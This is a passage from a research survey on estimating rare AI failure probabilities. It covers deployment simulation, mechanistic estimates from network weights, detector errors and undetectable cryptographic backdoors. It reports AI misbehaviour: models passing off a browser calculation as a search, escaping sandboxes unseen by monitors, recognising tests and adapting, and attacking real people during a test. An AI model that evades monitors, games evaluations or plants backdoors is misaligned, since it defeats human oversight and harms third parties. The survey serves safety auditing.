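An early version without safeguards made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk score. This method needs examples of the rare attacks during training, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

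### Forecasts checked against real traffic

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A developer can come close to this by testing a new model on conversations that people had with the previous one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and used an AI judge to look for misbehaviour. They took the share of bad answers as their forecast, then applied the same judge to the new model's real conversations after release.

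Simulating deployment is naive sampling from a realistic input distribution. Unlike most of the estimates in earlier sections, its estimates have been compared with what happened. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least that much, 13 cases allowed a comparison between the simulation and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

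However, for GPT-5.4, a forecast that simply assumed each type of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer learns which rates changed that much only after release.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, such as how tools behaved. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error from changes in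 what users asked would have been about a factor of 2.5.

Replayed conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of conventional evaluations. Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay conversations from the public WildChat dataset. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

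OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. They add that this would still miss failures that depend on a new ability or tool if the old conversations give the model no occasion to use it.

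## Estimating failure probability from a network's weights

All the estimates so far start from runs of the model, so they can only give a failure's probability if it leaves some trace in those runs. A mechanistic estimate is calculated from the network's weights instead. In principle, it can give a probability for a failure that nobody has seen or could produce on demand.

### A probability without an example

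A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. It is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, as far as anyone knows. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) uses hash functions to show that searching for a bad input can be hopeless. Suppose the valve AI contains a hidden rule that approves a dangerous setting whenever the hash of the request begins with 100 zeros. A red team could not feasibly find such a request. But an auditor who finds the rule can easily calculate the probability that a random request triggers it. Each bit is zero half the time, so the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

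The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example closer to a neural network, in which a failure detector flags an action only if some internal measure of it is too large in 20 specific directions at once. For each direction, the auditor might find a feature of the model that makes the measure large and is active on one input in 100. If these features are independent, the failure probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. About 10,000 random inputs would be enough to measure each feature's rate to within 10%, but no feasible number would show all 20 features active together.

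The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, and then correcting for that reason. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that such arguments often give reasonable answers, but that there is no formal theory of when to accept them.

As with Quadratic Logit Decomposition, a shared cause can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in 10 million has an odd property that activates all 20 features. The failure probability is then at least 10⁻⁷, which is 10³³ times the estimate. A test of a million inputs would probably contain no such input, and any two features would activate together on about 100 inputs whether or not the property existed. To correct the estimate, the auditor would have to find the shared cause inside the network.

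### One layer by hand

Nobody has a list of 20 such features for a real network. ARC's main approach is to follow the whole input distribution through the network, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest useful version of the method describes each layer with a normal distribution:

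1. Start with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the inputs.
2. For the weighted sums, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ, where W is the layer's matrix of weights. This step is exact.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance after the activation function, assuming that the sums were normally distributed.
4. Treat the result as a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, although it isn't quite one, and go on to the next layer.
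5. At the output, read off the probability of a failure.

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and a layer with two units:

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

The two sums each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, the two units each have mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, and their covariance is about 0.180. Suppose the output adds the two units, and anything above 5 is a failure. The output has mean 0.798 and variance 2 × 0.341 + 2 × 0.180 ≈ 1.04. A normal distribution with that mean and variance has a probability of about 1.9 in 100,000 of exceeding 5. The true probability is about 2.6 in 1,000, nearly 140 times higher.

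The mean and variance are right, but the shape is wrong. The output can't fall below zero and has a long upper tail. Cumulants measure this kind of departure from the normal shape. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance or, for two units, the covariance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth is related to the weight of its tails. For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero. In the example the output's third cumulant, κ₃, is 1.66, and including it changes the estimate to

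P(output > 5) ≈ Q(s) + (κ₃/6σ³) · (s² − 1) · φ(s).

Here σ is the output's standard deviation, s = 4.12 is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the threshold, Q(s) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds s, and φ is the standard normal density. The estimate rises to 3.6 in 10,000, which is still too low, but by a factor of seven instead of 140.

Tracking higher cumulants takes a lot of compute because they involve groups of units. A layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million different third-order cumulants, one for each way of choosing three units with repeats allowed.

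### Wide networks with random weights

Two units are a hard case for the normal approximation. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up hundreds of small and nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums are close to normal. The higher cumulants are therefore small, so tracking a few orders should be enough. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed that this works for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton on rare tokens.)

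Their method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs. For a network of width n and a target squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem covers sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, and the error is averaged over random choices of weights. It also requires a fairly small target error and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although experiments with ReLU showed the predicted scaling.

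Much of the work was deciding which terms the method could safely approximate. A quick way to approximate the covariance of two units after ReLU is to multiply their covariance before ReLU by the average slope of ReLU for each unit. In the worked example, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 instead of 0.18. In a random network of width 256, where two units typically have a correlation of about 1/16, the shortcut is off by only about 2%. But for a unit's own variance it gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and a wider network doesn't reduce that error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate those variances separately. When they removed this step and a related correction, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

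The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, at width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of its estimation method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, they sometimes needed less than 1/100 of the operations that sampling needed for the same error.

For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a unit's value exceeds 3. They gave the method about as much computation as running 5,695 samples through the network. Sampling with that much computation is of little use for probabilities much below one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error under 30% for probabilities about 100 times lower, or roughly 2 in a million. Naive sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that, over 1,000 times as many. The method remained the best of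 those tested until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. Below that, none did much better than always estimating zero.

These results are impressive, but the comparison covered only naive sampling, two ways of extrapolating from sampled values, and a constant estimate of zero. It left out the strongest alternatives, importance sampling and splitting, which can both work well when the inputs follow a known normal distribution.

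Depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest cumulant order it tracks. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. At eight hidden layers and width 256, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In narrow networks, adding higher orders can increase the error.

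Counting operations also overstates the method's advantage. On real hardware, it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller, and it often took longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unoptimised code that takes up most of the running time but performs a small share of the operations. That seems fixable, but for now using fewer operations often doesn't save time.

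### The matching sampling principle

The random networks are a test case for a much broader conjecture, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that for any architecture, there is a mechanistic estimator whose squared error is no larger than that of sampling for the same computing time. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network's structure, as long as the explanation isn't much longer than the list of weights.

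"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but the working rule is that a mechanistic estimate never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, and a first analysis of its weights suggests an average output of zero. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. A sampling estimate would jump to 1, but a mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100/2¹⁰⁰, because the tests cover only that share of the possible inputs. Raising it to 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

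This is the point of the approach, though it may seem perverse, because anyone who extrapolates from test results would be wrong about a model that behaves well only on tests.

The argument for the principle is that a surprising average should have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must produce it. Perhaps only 10 of the 100 input bits affect the output. An estimator with that information could check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact rate.

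An explanation could also merely state the answer. To prevent this, the full version of the principle requires one explanation to work for many related questions about the same network.

The theorem of Wu and colleagues proves the principle for networks whose weights have no structure to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* presents methods that roughly match or beat sampling on a few other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic formulas. The methods are further behind on a third problem, the permanents of random matrices. For trained networks, the principle remains a conjecture.

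An audit would also need a way to find the explanation. Under a stronger version of the principle, finding it should take at most a constant factor longer than training the network did. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks below 50%. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its work obsolete.

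Even if the principle is true, squared error is a weak standard for rare failures. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. If one combination in a billion opens the lock, estimating that probability as zero gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. A million random tries give an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁵, a thousand times worse. An estimator could therefore match sampling on very rare failures by always answering zero, which is useless to an auditor. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere would beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, because they have so much structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

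### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The networks in its most studied family take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Far cheaper |
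| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest network's task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. Its ReLU units divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, with a simple linear formula in each. In four wedges the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, the network's dividing line is slightly off from the correct one, and the size of the gap between the two lines gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring the rate to within 10% by naive sampling would take about 1.3 million runs.

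Checking every region this way quickly becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, researchers identified a few units that track the largest number so far, some of which leave out certain recent numbers. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other units are densely connected, which makes them hard to analyze this way, and the approximation errors add up. The Alignment Research Center says that matching the performance of sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough, and offers it as an open challenge.

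Estimates that drop high-order cumulants work on random networks because those cumulants are small. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and a method that drops them all would miss those effects of training. Wu and colleagues trained a small network by minimising a mechanistic estimate of its error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their accuracy guarantee no longer holds once the weights stop being random.

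Modelling a network one layer at a time also loses information about how the network calculated each value. Suppose a network computes the answer to the same complicated yes-or-no question in two different layers and fails if the answers match. The answers always match, so the network always fails. But an approximation that can't capture the calculation treats the answers as two independent coin tosses and gives a failure probability of 50%. The Alignment Research Center regards this as a fundamental flaw in the approach and concludes that an estimator needs to account for all the layers together.

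In *Competing with sampling*, the most direct attempt on a trained network uses one with a single very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. The researchers abandoned the approach of dropping high-order cumulants and instead used an explanation that describes the network as a polynomial, but they still needed an efficient way to sum the resulting infinite series. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledged that the center's researchers did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving learned structure. Quadratic Logit Decomposition works on small trained language models, but it starts from sampled runs and uses only the last layer's activations.

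The calculation also needs a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for the prompts people send to large language models. The Alignment Research Center is willing to learn the distribution from samples, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to look good but has not shaped nature that way. An estimate of a rare failure would then depend on the tails of the fitted distribution, which caused large errors when Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution to activations.

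### The objection from complexity theory

Complexity theory also gives reason to doubt that any such method can work efficiently for every network. A network can encode a logic puzzle so that it fails exactly when its input solves the puzzle. In 3-SAT, for example, each clause lists three conditions on true-or-false variables, and a solution must meet at least one condition in every clause. An algorithm that could estimate every network's failure probability to within a factor of two could distinguish a probability of zero from a positive one, and so determine whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can do that in polynomial time unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

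The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimates probably can't be found for every network, but argues that an audit doesn't need them. A random assignment has a 7/8 chance of satisfying a clause with three different variables, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of (7/8)ᶜ for the chance of satisfying a formula with C clauses. In one of the Center's examples, which has three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67%, but the true figure is 62.5% because no two clauses can fail together. Averaged over random formulas, the true probability is exactly (7/8)ᶜ.

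If somebody chose the formula because it has many solutions, the same estimate could be far too low. The reply is that the selection process contains the missing information. Training found the weights using limited computation, so a second process could run alongside it, record each piece of structure as training adds it, and update the estimate. The aim is to estimate the failure probability well enough to detect anything training selected for, such as a disposition to deceive, without having to solve every possible puzzle.

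This reply seems reasonable for a developer who monitors the whole training run, but it is much less help to an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If someone scrambled a network this way, or planted a failure in it and kept the method secret, the auditor would lack the information that the argument relies on. ARC regards watching the training process as the way around this problem.

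### An explanation that nobody reads

A mechanistic estimate, like a structural audit, is based on the system's internals. In a structural audit, an inspector can read the valve AI's rules, question them and compare the plant model with the plant. But the Alignment Research Center expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the failure probability, and the inspector would see only that estimate.

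Research that tries to explain models to people has not fully explained a large model either. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus over the past year from fully understanding how networks work to research with nearer-term uses in safety.

The conclusion of a structural audit can cover every request, whereas a mechanistic estimate of one in a trillion is a best guess that could be too high or too low. Even for random networks, the guarantee applies to the average error over many networks and doesn't limit the error for the network being audited.

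The matching sampling principle also doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defends this omission for explanations that a known process builds up during training, since the accuracy guarantee would then cover that process as well. But if a developer supplies an explanation that leaves out a dangerous mechanism, the estimate could be far too low with no sign of the error. A version of the principle with checkable explanations might let the estimator run longer by a factor of the number of parameters. For a trillion-parameter model, that would mean a trillion times as much computation, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

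## What every sampling-based estimate assumes

Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation all estimate how often a failure detector would flag a system on inputs from a stated distribution. The auditor wants to know how often the system will do harm in use. These two rates can differ by many orders of magnitude, and extra runs won't reduce the difference, because it comes from the inputs, the detector and how the system behaves under test. Mechanistic estimates also need an input distribution and a detector, so they have some of the same problems.

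### Inputs that change after the audit

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the audit and u(x) its probability in use. The algebra behind importance sampling also gives the failure probability in use:

F_use = F × (average of u(x)/p(x) over failing inputs drawn from p).

This holds as long as p gives some probability to every failing input that occurs in use.

In the valve AI's hard winter, the ratio is 10,000 for every failing request. But 99% of requests look just as they did before, so a general comparison of the new logs with the old ones would show only a slight change, despite the huge shift in failures.

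Wu and Hilton give two ways that a failure too rare to appear in training could become common later. An attacker may choose the input, or the model may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only on the training inputs. In the extreme case, an attacker who knows one failing input can send it every time, which raises the failure probability to 1 however small it was in the audit. Less deliberate changes, such as rewording a request, can also change a model's chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

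If u(x)/p(x) never exceeds some number R, then F_use is at most R × F. This is a reason to audit over a very wide distribution, so that no input is much more likely in use than in the audit. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs, which in the limit gives a uniform distribution that includes every catastrophic input.

But R can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives each 20-token prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. If one user in a million asks a particular question in exactly those words, R is at least 10⁸⁸. Even a proof that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵⁰ on uniform inputs would place no limit on failures in use. The Center accepts that catastrophic inputs found this way may be highly unrealistic, though it thinks making them rarer might still help.

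A mixture of plausible conditions works much better. Suppose the valve auditor lists 20 conditions, such as a hard winter, a new sensor supplier and a stolen operator login, and draws a twentieth of the cases from each. R is then at most 20 for any of these conditions or any blend of them, so a bound of one in a million over the mixture guarantees at most one in 50,000 under each. The guarantee doesn't cover conditions left off the list.

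The best evidence that ordinary shifts in what users ask are manageable comes from OpenAI's replayed conversations, where Williams and colleagues estimated that the largest error from such shifts was about a factor of 2.5. That is reassuring for misbehaviour common enough to measure directly. Estimates of a failure that depends on one request in a million are more vulnerable, because the share of such requests can change a hundredfold without anyone noticing.

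### Detectors that are wrong more often than the system

Suppose a system fails once in a million cases, and the failure detector catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless case in 10,000. In 100 million cases there will be 100 real failures and about 10,000 false alarms. About 99% of the flags are false, and the estimated failure probability is about 100 times too high.

| False alarms among harmless cases | False flags per 100 real ones | Share of flags that are false | Estimate divided by true value |
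|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 1,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 1% | 1.01 |

Importance sampling doesn't correct the detector's labeling errors. The weights correct for how the auditor chose the inputs, but they don't change the labels, so the estimate converges to the rate of flags. A learned proposal may even concentrate on false alarms. If 99% of its training examples are harmless cases that the detector wrongly flagged, it will mostly learn to produce more of them.

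Doctors face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the usual correction is simple. Let r be the rate of flags, s the share of real failures that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags. Then r = sF + f(1 − F), so

F = (r − f)/(s − f).

This correction works well for common failures. If r is 10.8%, s is 90% and f is 2%, the corrected failure probability is 10%. For the one-in-a-million failure, r is 1.01 in 10,000 and f is 1 in 10,000, so the answer depends on a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. To estimate F to within 10%, the auditor would need to know f to within one in 10 million, which takes about 10 billion cases already known to be harmless.

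It takes far less work to have people check the flags. If 1% of flags are real, reviewing a random 10,000 of them will turn up about 100 real failures, enough to measure the failure probability to within about 10%. The auditor can also keep the importance weights and count only the failures that a reviewer confirms. But the reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, the estimate is still about twice the true value. Using a second AI judge as the reviewer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's.

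Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, there would have been about 920 false alarms alongside the four real incidents, few enough for a team to read in a few days.

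Missed cases had caused more trouble. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. The larger search began by scanning for internet access, so it would have missed harm that didn't require it. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a useful failure rate either, because all four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet.

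### Failures that the detector misses

If a detector misses a fixed 23% of failures, the estimate is 23% too low, which hardly matters when other errors run to factors of ten. But miss rates are rarely fixed. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that an AI monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of sabotage attempts under standard attacks and up to 23% after researchers optimised the attacks. A miss rate measured on easy cases is therefore weak evidence of the miss rate on cases that a search, or a capable model, has selected for being hard to spot.

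Newer models also seem harder to catch. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

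An auditor can look for misses by reviewing cases that the detector passed, but this again requires a very large sample. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of missed failures above one in a million takes 3 million careful reviews with nothing found. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead presents the counts from its cheating monitor as lower bounds. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated its miss rate on cheating that people had identified by hand. Reporting a lower bound seems right for a detector with few false alarms and an uncertain number of misses.

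There are some failures that no detector will flag, however large the sample. Suppose the valve auditor's detector checks the pressure for an hour after each approval, but some of the approved settings slowly corrode a pipe that bursts a year later. The auditor would count these approvals as successes, and testing more cases would only increase the auditor's confidence in an estimate that leaves out the burst pipe.

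For very capable systems, the Alignment Research Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model judge the stronger one's actions. The weaker model could have more time, question the stronger model about each part of its plan, run its own experiments and treat anything it doesn't understand as dangerous. If it still recognises only one harmful action in 1,000, the estimate will be 1,000 times too low, but it won't be zero. The Center gives the example of a burglar who fools a vault's sensors so well that they detect the tampering only once in a trillion attempts. A good enough estimator could measure that one-in-a-trillion chance, and developers could train the vault's AI to reduce it.

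This reply fails if the judge has no chance of recognising some harmful action and the stronger model can predict this. The Center hopes to deal with such cases by examining whether an action looked harmless because it was harmless or because the model selected it to look harmless. It has not made better detectors a priority because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation than at detection.

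### Systems that recognise a test

A test measures how a system behaves in use only if the system behaves the same way in the test. Current models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

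A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought, and Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether it acts. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores how much awareness of a test shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

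Without that information, a good test result is ambiguous. For example, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found that newer models behaved better than the earlier Mythos 5, but disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Suppose a deceptive system never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in a fraction a of test cases. The test measures (1 − a) times the true failure probability. If a is 96%, the estimate is 25 times too low, which an auditor could allow for with a safety factor, but if a is 99.9999%, it is a million times too low. Even the factor of 25 is optimistic, because the cases that raise no suspicion are probably those with the fewest opportunities to do harm.

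Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. An auditor who excludes such cases as unrealistic could miss the most important failures.

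The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, and OpenAI's work showed that replaying real conversations partly achieves this. This is harder with agents, because the tools and data around the agent must also be convincing, and one inconsistent reply from a simulated tool may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

### A wide distribution and a demanding definition

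Xu replies, as with red teams, that a deceptive system will occasionally mistake a test for real use, and that an estimator could register those mistakes even if no one sees one. According to Wu and Hilton, this requires an input distribution wide enough to give a nonzero probability to any input that could occur in use, and a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

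Suppose a deceptive system mistakes one test in 10 million for real use, and takes a catastrophic action in one out of 100 of those mistakes. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁹. A harmless system that could cause the same catastrophe only by making ten unrelated errors in a row, each with a chance of one in 1,000, has a failure probability of 10⁻³⁰. An auditor could tell the two systems apart even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a billion.

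This clever use of a small number avoids the problem of the ratio R, because the auditor wants to judge the system's disposition, not estimate a rate in use. But the method needs a detector that almost never raises false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in a billion, both systems will appear to have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this risk, since strange but harmless actions might fool a judge model as altered pictures fool image classifiers.

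The proposal also needs an estimator that can measure probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or below for complicated behaviour in a large model, without first finding an example of that behaviour. Existing methods have estimated such low probabilities in language models only for much simpler events, mostly single tokens.

Even a perfect estimator would miss a system that waits for an input the auditor can't produce. The Center's answer is that the auditor must understand future inputs as well as the system does. If the system can predict that a certain opportunity will come, the estimate has to include that prediction, but nobody has a method for this yet.

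A system could also avoid detection without recognising tests. The Center points out that models usually spend longer in use than in training, so a system could misbehave at random, very rarely. If it does so once in 10 million inputs, a test of a million inputs would probably miss it, while a deployment of a billion would produce about 100 catastrophes. Rare-event estimation is better suited to this case, because the failure probability is the same in the test as in use.

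### Failures with no trail leading to them

Splitting, the cross-entropy method and most adversarial search need a score that improves as an input gets closer to failure. Suppose the valve AI approves any setting when a 64-bit reference number in the request has one particular value. A random reference number matches with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. An auditor testing a billion random requests a second would wait nearly 600 years on average for a match. All requests that don't match get the same score, so splitting has no intermediate levels to use.

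An event this rare could still be measured if the AI's internal score rose slightly with each correct leading bit. Splitting could then pass through 64 levels, each with a probability of one half. With independent draws at every level, about 410,000 draws in total would estimate the same 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to within 10%.

In ordinary use the exact trigger would never fire, so an estimate of practically zero would be correct. The estimate becomes dangerously wrong once someone who knows the trigger number starts using it.

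### Backdoors with a cryptographic lock

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide triggers so well that finding them would require breaking standard cryptography. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company can later sell customers guaranteed approval through a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

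The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original model and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's output. Finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original is then as hard as forging a signature.

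The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who can read every weight. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed while training adjusts the second. The trainer draws the first set from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. In the version with cosine units, adding the secret to any input flips the sign of every unit, which flips the classification.

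| | Signature backdoor | Random-weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Access that does not reveal it | Running the model on chosen inputs | All the weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine units), or the planted clique problem is (ReLU units) |
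| Someone who sees a triggered input | Still can't trigger a new one | Can trigger any input |

The auditor's level of access matters a great deal. An auditor who reads the weights of a model with a signature backdoor may well notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. No efficient method can detect the random-weight backdoor, even by working from the weights, unless the cryptographic assumption behind it fails. An estimator that reliably gave different answers for the clean and altered networks would break that assumption.

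The second result is a proof of concept, because developers normally go on to train all of a network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden direction would survive that. They showed that further training may not remove the signature backdoor, because a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that ordinary gradient training leaves it unchanged.

They also suggest ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The client could require proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure, as long as the proof also covers the random numbers. The client could also average the model's output over many slightly noisy copies of each input, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger trigger, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers.

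Later work narrows the threat from attackers who can only tamper with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

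Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard lattice problem. The result does not cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did.

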